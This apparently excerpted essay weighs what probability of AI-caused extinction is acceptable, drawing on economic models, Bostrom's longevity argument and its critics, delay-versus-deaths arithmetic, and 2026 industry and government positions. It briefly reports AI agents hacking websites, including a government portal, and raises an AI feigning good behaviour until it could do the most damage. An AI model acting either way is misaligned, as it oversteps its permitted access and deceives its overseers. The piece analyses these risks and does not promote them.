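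At γ = 1.5, their utility function can't rise above 2. It is 1.99 when consumption is 47,000 times subsistence, so any further wealth from AI would raise utility by less than half a percent. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million, compared with Jones's $250,000. Replacing the 430 with Jones's 6, and changing nothing else in their calculation, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

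| | Jones, one-off gamble | Growiec and Prettner |
|---|---|---|
| Growth with AI | 10% | 30% |
| Value of a year of life at γ = 1.5 | 6 years of consumption | About 430 years of consumption |
| Acceptable risk at γ = 1.5 | About 10% | 0.28% |
| Acceptable risk at γ = 2 | 4.9% | About 0.001% |
| Acceptable risk at or near γ = 1 | 35% | 45% |

The last row fits this explanation. With γ = 1, a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption in Growiec and Prettner's model, not far from the 6 in Jones's, and the two models roughly agree.

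Growiec and Prettner vary γ, the growth rate and the discount rate, and describe their results as robust to a wide range of parameters, but they keep today's consumption at the same multiple of subsistence throughout. The 0.28% figure is weak support for a limit that low unless a person would give up 430 years' consumption for one more year of life.

They also leave out the benefit of longer lives. They treat Jones's medical benefits as equivalent to a lower background risk of extinction from causes such as asteroids and pandemics, and reply that this risk is tiny compared with the danger from AI. But Jones was counting ordinary deaths from cancer and heart disease, which amount to 1% of the population a year. If a third of their 3% discount rate stood for ordinary mortality and AI halved that mortality, their planner would accept a risk of about 17%, even with a year of life valued at 430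 years of consumption.

Their doubts about γ itself are better founded. They consider 1.5 realistic based on studies of individual behaviour, but point out that nobody knows whether it describes how humanity should treat a risk of extinction. In this kind of model, γ represents both how much people dislike gambling and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time, and the two need not go together.

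### Making AI safer first

In both of Jones's versions, society can only accept or refuse the danger. Houlden's extension adds the option of a six-month pause. AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, and safety work during the pause lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. Depending on γ and the discount rate, the effect of the pause on the value of the future ranges from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%. The pause is worthwhile when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger risk reduction. In the other cases, the loss from delaying growth outweighs the benefit of the added safety.

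Houlden also calculated the best length of pause if the yearly risk falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. Some of the pauses were long, including one of 13 years that takes the yearly risk from 1% to 0.27%. In August 2025 Houlden found an error in the code behind the post's table. The corrected table includes pauses missing from the original, which had reported that many societies shouldn't pause at all. The best length depends heavily on how fast safety improves, which a later section discusses.

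Spending on safety can reduce the risk, as delay can. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that society will build AI and asks how much it should spend to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's output per person. How much society should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years, safety work could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's national output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of national output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

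He then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best share to spend on safety averaged 8.1% of output, though it was zero in a third of the runs, usually because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. The calculation counts only people alive today. A 1% risk is well below the 4.9% threshold from his earlier model, so a society could reasonably go ahead with AI at that level and still want to spend a large part of its income on making it safer.

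Companies may not behave like the planner in any of these models. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that in a large enough market, firms race to build AGI even when its expected value is negative. Each firm would then be running a risk above the break-even level, even if it knew what that level was.

### Which inputs give an answer between 1% and 10%

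A threshold of 1% to 10% is what Jones's one-off model produces for most values of γ above 1, provided that AI brings wealth and not longer lives. Starting from the worked case (γ = 2, a year of life worth 6 years of consumption, 10% growth and an effective discount rate of 2%) and changing one input at a time gives these break-even risks:

| Input changed | Lower answer | Higher answer |
|---|---|---|
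| Risk aversion, γ | 1.0% at γ = 4 | 10% at γ = 1.5 |
| Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | 1.0% at 32.5 | 10% at 2.5 |
| Growth with AI | 1.5% at 3% a year | 7.1% at infinite consumption |
| Effective discount rate, including mortality | 3.5% at 1% a year | 5.7% at 5% a year |

Anyone who defends a 1% threshold based on growth alone therefore has to believe either that γ is about 4 or that a year of life is worth more than 30 years of consumption. A threshold above 10% requires γ below 1.5 or a fairly low value of life.

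Break-even risk varies with income and γ. The value of a year of life rises with income, so if everyone has the same utility function, the poor should accept more risk than the rich. With γ = 2, an American who lives on $20,000 a year has a break-even risk of 10%, and one who lives on $80,000 has 2.4%. Jones, a senior fellow at the Stanford institute SIEPR, makes the same point about poor and rich countries in its article *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* He also suggests that the entrepreneurs designing AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Someone with γ close to 1 would accept a 35% risk, while someone with γ = 3 would accept 2%, even if they agreed about everything AI could do.

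All these figures measure a good life by consumption and survival. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that such measures leave out much of what would make life after AGI good. Counting the answers to the great questions that Aaronson mentions would raise the threshold, while counting a loss of purpose or freedom would lower it.

The assumption about health is the most likely to move the break-even risk outside the 1% to 10% range. In the worked case, AI would only have to cut the death rate from 1% to 0.89% a year, raising life expectancy from 100 years to about 112, for the break-even risk to pass 10%. An AI able to make the economy grow five times as fast would probably lower the death rate by at least that much. Someone who expects that growth and still wants a threshold below 10% therefore needs a reason from outside this model, such as the view that extinction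 is worse than the same number of separate deaths.

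## Deriving a threshold from longer lives

In Jones's model, longer lives justified a far bigger risk than extra wealth did. In his 2026 working paper, Bostrom sets economic growth aside and asks how much risk longer lives alone would justify. He expects that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could cure diseases and reverse ageing if it had good goals.

Bostrom thinks humanity is like a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation could kill the patient, but if it works, it brings many more years in better health. Opponents of building superintelligence often compare it to Russian roulette instead, but a player who puts the gun down is safe, whereas ageing will kill everyone alive if nothing else does first. Bostrom therefore writes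 that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", reversing the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

The comparison with surgery leaves out other people. A patient's family survives a failed operation, but a failed superintelligence would kill the family too. Most objections to Bostrom's argument are based on this difference.

Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view, so he counts only people who already exist. He also leaves out considerations he calls "arcane", such as aliens, digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. This surprised readers who knew him for his work on the value of future generations. He replied to critics on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or that he endorses it overall. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and that its implications are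 worth working out.

### Launch now or never

In the simplest version of the calculation, humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. If the launch goes wrong, everyone dies at once.

Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy of about 73. He assumes that with superintelligence, everyone's yearly chance of dying would stay at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

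If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This is the break-even rule from the first section, with value measured in years of life.

Bostrom also gives a version that allows for better lives as well as longer ones. Let m0 and m1 be the yearly hazard of death before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is then the better bet if

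x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

A constant hazard m gives a life expectancy of 1/m, so when quality stays the same this reduces to the first formula.

| Remaining life after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

In the first row, AI adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because it improves medicine without stopping ageing. Even that gain gives a break-even risk of 33%.

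Bostrom admits that he picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", and one reader pointed out that he could have picked a million. The choice makes little difference to the break-even risk, which is already 90% at a life expectancy of 400 years and just under 100% at a million.

The 97% refers only to human extinction. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with bad goals might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate an even higher chance of building one. Failure might also be worse than extinction. A reader suggested that a few powerful people could use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as present life is good, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 49%.

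Bostrom told a critic that the calculation shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%. He does not recommend accepting that much risk. The calculation leaves out how people share the gains, whether later years of life are worth as much as earlier ones, and the option of waiting until AI is safer. His other models include some of these factors, and he writes in the paper that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

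Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" because he thinks it lets Bostrom publish reckless conclusions and then disown them as the output of a calculation. Bostrom's wording gives this complaint some support. In his conclusion, he calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this holds only on a person-affecting view. The PDF of his paper says it "becomes clear" that people will live longer on average if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while the LessWrong version says "becomes plausible". When another critic predicted that people would quote the paper carelessly, Bostrom agreed that they might, but he defended the exercise as normal philosophy and pointed out that several of his earlier papers had done the same for the impersonal view.

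### Working backwards from 1% and 10%

The formula also shows how much longer people would have to live to justify a given threshold. If people now have 40 years left, a break-even risk of p requires raising that to 40/(1 − p) years.

| Break-even risk | Remaining life needed | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40.4 years | About 5 months |
| 2% | 40.8 years | About 10 months |
| 5% | 42.1 years | 2.1 years |
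| 10% | 44.4 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 80 years | 40 years |

Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest, so a gain of 4.4 years is small by comparison. Anyone who expects AI to improve health a lot, and who cares only about how long people now alive will live, should have a threshold well above 10%.

On this calculation, even a small chance that AI would end ageing can justify a substantial risk. Suppose a successful launch has a probability s of giving people 1,400 years, and that otherwise they still get 40. Their life expectancy after a successful launch is then 40 + 1,360s years. The break-even risk is 94% if s is 50% and 77% if s is 10%. A 10% risk of extinction is justified if s is at least about one in 300.

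That is a reason to distrust the result. Like the arguments about very small probabilities in the first section, it depends entirely on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, and in the formula the thousandth extra year is worth as much as the first.

The average also doesn't show who benefits. The break-even risk would again be about 10% if one person in 300 got the full 1,400 years and the other 299 risked their lives for no gain. A LessWrong reader imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would get the treatments. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four and a half hours, and the break-even risk would be around 0.001%.

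The calculation also assumes that ageing will continue unless someone builds superintelligence. If ordinary medicine had a 25% chance of giving people now alive the same 1,400 years, the break-even risk would fall to 73%. It would reach 10% only if that chance were about 90%, and zero if medicine were certain to succeed. Another reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though he says it could justify delaying AI considerably. Bostrom replied that longevity research has progressed slowly so far, though he hoped AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

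Another suggestion was cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it works, people could wait for safer AI without giving up their chance of a long life, and trying it kills nobody. Bostrom thought there was a decent chance that current methods preserve people well enough to be revived, but noted that hardly anyone has signed up.

### When distant years count for less

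Most of the 1,400 years are far in the future, so discounting reduces the threshold a lot. With a yearly discount rate r, the condition for launching becomes

x < 1 − (m1 + r)/(m0 + r).

At a discount rate of 3% a year, one of the rates Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%. Even an AI that abolished death would raise it only to 45%. The break-even risk would fall to 10% for a person with a discount rate of about 22%, who cares a fifth less about each year than about the one before.

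People may also value extra years less the more they already have. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining life and tails kills them at once, though the bet breaks even under the simple formula. Drawing on health economics research, he uses a utility function in which the value of a life grows with its length raised to the power 0.74. Without discounting, this lowers the break-even risk for 1,400 years of life only slightly, to 93%.

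But someone with that utility function would still accept a 40% chance of immediate death in order to double their remaining life, which seems far more than most people would accept. We can start from a person's own answer instead. Let d be the highest chance of immediate death they would accept to double the years they have left. If they would accept the same chance for every further doubling, then, since going from 40 years to 1,400 takes 5.13 doublings, their break-even risk x satisfies

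1 − x = (1 − d)^5.13.

| Accepted risk of death to double remaining life | Break-even risk for 1,400 years |
|---|---|
| 40% | 93% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 1% |

A threshold of 1% to 10% therefore makes sense for someone who is very cautious about risking their own life. At 10%, they would refuse an operation that doubled their remaining years if it killed more than one patient in 50, and at 1%, they would refuse it if it killed more than one in 500.

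Häggström thinks most people would refuse Bostrom's bet at almost any odds. He guesses, without survey data, that the average person would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Another critic made a similar point by observing that societies give extreme longevity no priority and often treat the wish for it as a neurosis of the rich.

If Häggström is right about how people would answer, caution about their own lives is probably not the whole explanation. Many people would surely accept surgery with a one-in-500 risk of death if it doubled their remaining years. An AI apocalypse would also kill everyone they know, and the question brings that to mind. A defender of Bostrom could say that people who refuse are confused about their own interests. Häggström calls this paternalism. He does not reject all paternalism, but he rejects it when it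 involves a large chance of killing everyone.

### Killing 97% so that 3% live longer

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that superintelligence would kill. A critic on LessWrong used this to construct a bargain in which an AI is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is then 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, compared with a baseline of 40. Judged by that average, the bargain is an improvement, even though it kills about 7.8 billion people to benefit 240 million.

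Nearly everyone would find this horrifying. The critic argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider Bostrom's gamble worse. The mass killing leaves 240 million survivors who can have descendants, whereas the gamble has a 97% chance of leaving nobody. So if the killing is unacceptable, the gamble must be too. The critic added that the killing would still be unacceptable if a lottery gave everyone the same chance of surviving.

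Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing technology to progress, even if both had the same results by some measure. He also noted that the lottery would leave some people with vastly longer lives than others, which matters to those who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

Both replies have some force, but they rely on values that the life-expectancy calculation leaves out. Anyone who appeals to those values must also apply them to the gamble. A company that knowingly launches an AI with a 10% chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing progress. The objection also holds at much lower percentages, because most people would condemn an AI that was certain to kill 800 million people in return for very long lives for the rest. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat life expectancy as the only test, but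 it does not establish what the threshold should be.

### Extinction and eight billion separate deaths

People often measure extinction by the number of people it would kill. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) does this in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* to explain why mathematicians should work on AI safety. If they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Counting future generations would only strengthen his case, but leaving them out could lead someone deciding whether to accept a risk to underestimate it. Jones raised a similar worry about his own model.

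The person-affecting view does not require ignoring this, because people now alive may want humanity to continue. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected on LessWrong that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. A count of healthy years includes none of these wishes. Bostrom answered that caring about family gives reasons both for and against delay, because people also love their parents, who have less time to wait. He suggested that AI could help people understand a world whose machines are already mysterious to most of them. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end needed a separate analysis, which he had left for possible future work.

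A small extension of his formula shows how much this wish could matter. Suppose a person values humanity's survival as much as S extra years of their own life. Assume also that humanity would survive without superintelligence, and that a successful launch would not change what its survival is worth. The launch is then worth the risk if (1 − x) × (1,400 + S) > 40 + S, or

x < 1,360/(1,400 + S).

| Value of humanity's survival, compared with one's own remaining life | Break-even risk, no discounting | Break-even risk, 3% discounting |
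|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 44% |
| Equal | 94% | 28% |
| 10 times as much | 76% | 6.7% |
| 100 times as much | 25% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 times as much | 3.3% | 0.08% |

A mild preference for humanity's survival hardly changes the result if people don't discount distant years of their own lives. With 3% discounting, a person who values humanity's survival about 6 times as much as their own remaining life has a threshold of 10%, and one who values it about 77 times as much has a threshold of 1%. Both attitudes seem possible for a parent, or for anyone who would risk their life for their country.

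Commenters under Bostrom's post argued at length about whether people really care this much. One of his defenders pointed to falling birth rates and to politics that deals almost entirely with people now alive. The defender also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked plainly about human extinction did not find it uniquely bad. A critic replied that almost any politician would be appalled if everyone became infertile, even if those now alive lived happily until they died. Bostrom observed that governments spend much less on preventing climate change and managing nuclear waste than on amenities for current citizens.

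Spending and birth rates are weak evidence here. People may do little for distant generations because they doubt they can help, whereas preventing extinction this decade would plainly make a difference. The infertility example isolates the right question better, but nobody in the discussion had data on how people answer it.

### Who gains by age and health

An average of 40 remaining years covers everyone from infants to people in hospices, but each person's break-even risk depends on how long they would otherwise live. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or unhappy should generally want superintelligence sooner than those who are comfortable and secure, because they have less to lose and cannot wait as long.

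| Remaining life without AI | AI adds 20 years | AI raises it to 1,400 years | The same, with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 25% | 96% | 34% |
| 40 years | 33% | 97% | 44% |
| 10 years | 67% | 99% | 76% |
| 1 year | 95% | 99.9% | 97% |

If every year counts equally and AI ends ageing, even a young adult has a break-even risk of 96%. One reader complained that Bostrom's paper takes the viewpoint of someone over 60 with cancer and no family, which is unfair under these assumptions. The complaint is stronger if AI adds only 20 years or if people discount the future, because a 20-year-old and a dying patient would then disagree widely about a risk of 50%.

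How to combine these interests is a moral question. Many people think policy should give extra weight to those who are worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours building superintelligence sooner, because he counts the sick and the old as worse off. The average person in a poor country also has fewer years left than the average person in a rich one, even though poor countries have younger populations, because lives there are shorter.

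Someone could object that the young should come first because the old have already had their share of life. Bostrom answers with a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, when there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because they have lived less so far.

The objection is stronger if about seventy years make a full life and later years add little. Ending ageing would then be worth much less, and the young would have the most to lose from a failed launch. If nearly everyone reached seventy without AI, the threshold would depend mainly on how much AI improved the years before that age. A 10% improvement would justify a risk of about 9%.

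Bostrom thinks people who hold this view mistake the miseries of old age for a limit on how much life is worth having. People who are ill, lonely and in pain may not want many more years, but rejuvenation would remove much of what makes those years bad. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Patients who were still alive a year later were willing to give up even less. The study is good evidence that very old people value another year of life even in poor health, but it doesn't show how much a healthy person would value their nine-hundredth year.

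## Counting what slower AI would cost

About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, according to Bostrom. If AI could have saved those people, each day of delay means more deaths, and people who want AI to go faster say their opponents don't count them.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He called deaths that AI would have prevented, had it been built, "a form of murder". His examples included deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire.

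In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) makes a more careful case for faster AI, which he expects to bring better medicine and much greater prosperity to billions of people now alive. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime. (At today's death rate, the number is closer to 620 million.) He also thinks that extinction from AI is very unlikely and that delay would do little to prevent it.

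### Could medicine go ahead without the dangerous part?

In a reply in Fortune (2023), Andreessen was asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and about the lives that AI might end. One of Barnett's readers similarly suggested that developers could speed up specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and slow down the large language models that cause most of the worry.

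Barnett doubts that this would work. New treatments need factories, supply chains and clinics as well as discoveries. He argues that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction, that did not exist yet. He expects most of the benefit to come from general-purpose AI that can do almost any human job, which is also the kind people fear.

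He adds that an AI able to wipe out humanity would have to be extraordinarily capable, and so could presumably cure ageing too. This is a fair claim about ability, but the two outcomes need not be equally likely. A cure, unlike a catastrophe, requires an AI that does what people want, followed by trials, manufacturing and delivery.

The word "murder" is harder to defend. In a LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader argued that a government that blocks medical progress harms patients much as someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head would. Another replied that people blame the disease when a patient dies, and that nobody can sue a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. Most people distinguish between killing and failing to save. Even if we grant Andreessen's side the point and treat every death from delay as a killing, we still have to weigh those deaths against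 the risk of catastrophe.

### The exchange rate between delay and risk

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.78% of a world population of 8 billion. If AI would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would mean 62 million more deaths. The delay would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the probability of extinction by 0.78 percentage points, since extinction would kill all 8 billion people.

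The exact figure is slightly lower when the risk is high, because some of the people who die waiting would have died in the launch anyway. If p is the risk of launching now and D is the share of people who die in a year, the delay breaks even when it lowers the risk by

(1 − p) × D/(1 − D).

With a 20% risk, that is about 0.6 points.

The assumption that AI would prevent all deaths matters much more:

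| What AI would do | Lives lost through a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk that makes up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent all deaths at once | 62 million | 0.78 points |
| Prevent a tenth of deaths | 6.2 million | 0.08 points |
| Prevent all deaths, after ten years of trials | 62 million, ten years later | 0.78 points |
| The same, with later deaths discounted at 3% a year | Equivalent to 46 million | 0.58 points |
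| Prevent all deaths, but a year's delay holds the cures up by only three months | 15.5 million | 0.19 points |

Clinical trials don't by themselves reduce the harm from delay, though people often argue that they do because patients would have to wait for the cures anyway. The third row shows why. If AI arrives a year later and trials still take ten years, the cures reach patients in year 11 instead of year 10, and a full year's worth of people die in between. Trials reduce the harm from delay only if they are the bottleneck. If hospitals already had more promising drugs than they could test, AI that arrived a year later might hold up the best cures by only a few months.

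Barnett's two examples are both far from break-even if AI would prevent all deaths. He accepts a one-year delay that lowers the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, when a reduction of 0.78 points would be enough to justify it. He refuses a ten-year delay that lowers the risk by one point, which would need a reduction of about 7.8 points to be justified. But if AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of about 0.78 points would justify the ten-year delay, and he should accept it.

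Counting lives instead of years of life also overstates the case for speed when AI's medical benefits are modest. Most people who die in a given year are old, whereas extinction would kill the young as well. Suppose each death that AI prevented gave the patient ten more years, and extinction took 40 years from the average person. If AI prevented a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would then be justified if it cut the risk by only 0.02 percentage points. If AI ended ageing, the old would gain as much as the young, and the figure would stay at 0.78.

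A slowdown need not stop medical progress. One participant in an online debate favoured spending about ten years working with closely controlled AI systems no more capable than top human experts before anyone built far more capable ones. If those systems could prevent a third of deaths in the meantime, the loss from each year of delay would fall to about 0.5 points. Another participant wanted to move the roughly $200 billion a year that companies were spending on AI into research on ageing, which received less than $10 billion. The reply was that people have a poor record of turning money into medical progress on demand.

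The exchange rate between risk and delay limits how long anyone should wait, because a delay cannot remove more risk than there is. Someone who expects AI to end all death should accept a delay of at most about 15 months if they put the risk at 1%, or about 13 and a half years if they put it at 10%, and should wait that long only if doing so would remove the whole risk.

These figures count only people now alive. If Bostrom's 10^16 future people count too, cutting extinction risk by less than a millionth of a percentage point would outweigh the 62 million deaths. Barnett rejects this calculation. He argues that experts cannot agree on what a housing policy will do in twenty years, so nobody should claim to know what an AI policy will do over billions of years. He also argues that an AI that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation of its own, so the disaster would be the death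 of 8 billion people, not the loss of everything that might have followed.

His first point is weaker for extinction than for housing, because we can easily predict one long-run effect of extinction, that no people will live afterwards. The second depends on whether the AI's civilisation would contain anything worth having. It might have no conscious beings, or might pursue goals that nobody now alive would recognise as good. Barnett thinks the doubt about machine consciousness rests on a confusion. Only someone who shares his confidence can leave most future generations out of the count, because even a small chance that he is wrong leaves an enormous expected loss.

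### Growth and discoveries

Slower AI would also make people poorer than they could have been. Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2% of the value their technologies create, while the rest goes to everyone else. If AI follows this pattern, the public would bear nearly all the losses from a slowdown, just as it would bear nearly all the harm from a catastrophe.

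Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI strategy, described the benefits that a ban on superintelligence might block in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark. Ball imagined a system that had largely solved mathematics, compressed a century of science into five or ten years, and was better than anyone at law and programming. He expected such a system by about 2030, without the dangers Tegmark fears. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. He shares Ball's enthusiasm for AlphaFold and self-driving cars, so the two disagree mainly about the most powerful systems.

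Some of the abilities are already here. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, reports that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. In a comment beside the statement, the computer scientist Dawn Song writes that AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software, a skill that companies can use to repair their programs and criminals can use to break into them. Faster research also has both benefits and dangers, and the signatories fear that it could advance AI beyond anyone's ability to control it.

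Jones's growth model can be used to estimate roughly how much the lost wealth matters. With γ = 2, the future with AI was worth 341.7. If the economy first spends another year growing at 2% instead of 10%, the total falls to 341.0, a loss of about 0.2%. Lowering the risk of extinction by roughly 0.2 percentage points would make up for it. With γ = 1, where extra wealth stays valuable for longer, the reduction needed is about 0.7 points. For most values of γ above 1, a year of lost growth matters a good deal less than a year of lost cures, provided the cures are as good as Bostrom hopes.

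A delay also postpones discoveries without preventing them. If AI explains quantum gravity in 2031 instead of 2030, people lose a year of knowing the answer. The century of science that Ball imagines would be lost for good only under a ban that never ended.

### Nuclear power and other precedents

In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Aaronson recalls that anti-nuclear activists in the 1970s and 1980s felt certain they were protecting the world from meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. They helped to burden the industry with bureaucracy and drive up its costs, reasoning that if a plant was cheap enough to compete, it was not yet safe enough. The world burned more fossil fuel instead, and Aaronson concludes that the activists were in fact destroying the human future.

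He gives them nearly all the blame, although nuclear plants also had to compete with cheap coal and gas. Still, the mistake may have done a lot of harm. Alexander writes that expanding nuclear power at full speed might have led to one or two more accidents like Chernobyl, but would have saved the tens of thousands of people who die each year from fossil-fuel pollution. He sees the same pattern in medical research, where fear of a handful of deaths from unethical studies has led to rules that he believes have killed hundreds of thousands of people through delays.

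These losses are serious, but small compared with extinction. Suppose that abandoning nuclear power caused 30,000 deaths a year for 50 years, or 1.5 million in total. That is about the number of expected deaths from a 0.02% risk of human extinction. If climate change eventually made the toll a hundred times larger, it would be equivalent to a risk of about 2%. So even if a society's caution led to a mistake this bad, it would still save lives in expectation if it also reduced extinction risk by a few percentage points.

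People can also reverse a policy that proves too cautious. Andreessen regrets that the United States never built the 1,000 reactors that President Nixon wanted by 2000, but says Americans can build them "anytime we decide we want to". The deaths from pollution in the meantime are irreversible, but the survivors can still change the policy. Extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake, which is also why Alexander would not stake everything on even a good bet.

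Alexander's second objection concerns how to choose a precedent. If Osama bin Laden set up a laboratory to make a supervirus, he could truthfully say that exaggerated fear of new technology had often done more harm than the technology. Anyone would still be right to shut him down, because we know what this particular laboratory is for. Engineers can predict how a faulty reactor will fail, but a faulty AI might pretend to work well until it could do the most damage.

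Barnett says he cannot think of a case in which general caution about a momentous technology clearly proved right, and asks whether Britain should have industrialised more slowly. But history cannot include a case in which a technology wiped out humanity, because nobody would be here to cite it. Caution has sometimes proved right on a smaller scale. Tegmark cites thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He greatly overstates the number of American victims. US regulators kept asking for more safety data and never approved the drug for that use, so most of the affected children were born in other countries.

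Barnett's better historical point is that planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. He believes language models have improved the same way. This process works only if people notice the failures and survive them. In the months after his post, AI agents from OpenAI hacked into websites including an Australian government portal, and other companies then reported similar incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). Barnett could say that people noticed and survived these failures. But he had also written that there was no evidence of AI systems merely pretending to behave well, and incidents like these make good behaviour in ordinary conversations less reassuring.

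### Handing the lead to rivals

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies asked for the slowdown that Andreessen had condemned. Dario Amodei of Anthropic went first, warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that progress should be slower than it could be, though still rapid. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes him as saying that safety measures have significant costs but that "pacing will be well worth this cost". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

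So did the US government. Ten days after Amodei's essay, Donald Trump told the United Nations that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He promised that the Department of Justice would watch AI closely but rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it.

On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, quotes him opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily NewsKquotes "any form of globalist regulation". The first version rules out strong domestic laws, and the second mainly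 rules out international ones. The second is closer to his wording at the United Nations, but in both versions he also opposes "anything to control and stifle" the technology, so the practical difference may be small.

His government does try to slow other countries' AI. In the same week, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get a US licence before supplying customers there with advanced American chips. The aim is to keep computing power away from China and other adversaries.

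The argument for such a policy is that less careful developers will take the lead if careful ones slow down. This argument can be about safety as well as patriotism. Suppose the leading developer runs a 10% risk of catastrophe and could cut it to 8% by pausing, but a rival who overtook it would run a 15% risk. The pause raises the overall risk of catastrophe if the chance of losing the lead is above about 29%, even without counting the deaths during the pause. Bostrom notes that the leader is currently only a few months ahead, so a long pause by one company would probably hand over the lead.

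That is an argument against one developer pausing alone, but not much of one against everyone slowing down together. *Pacing the Frontier* says competition prevents any company or country from slowing down by itself, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down jointly. Altman said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

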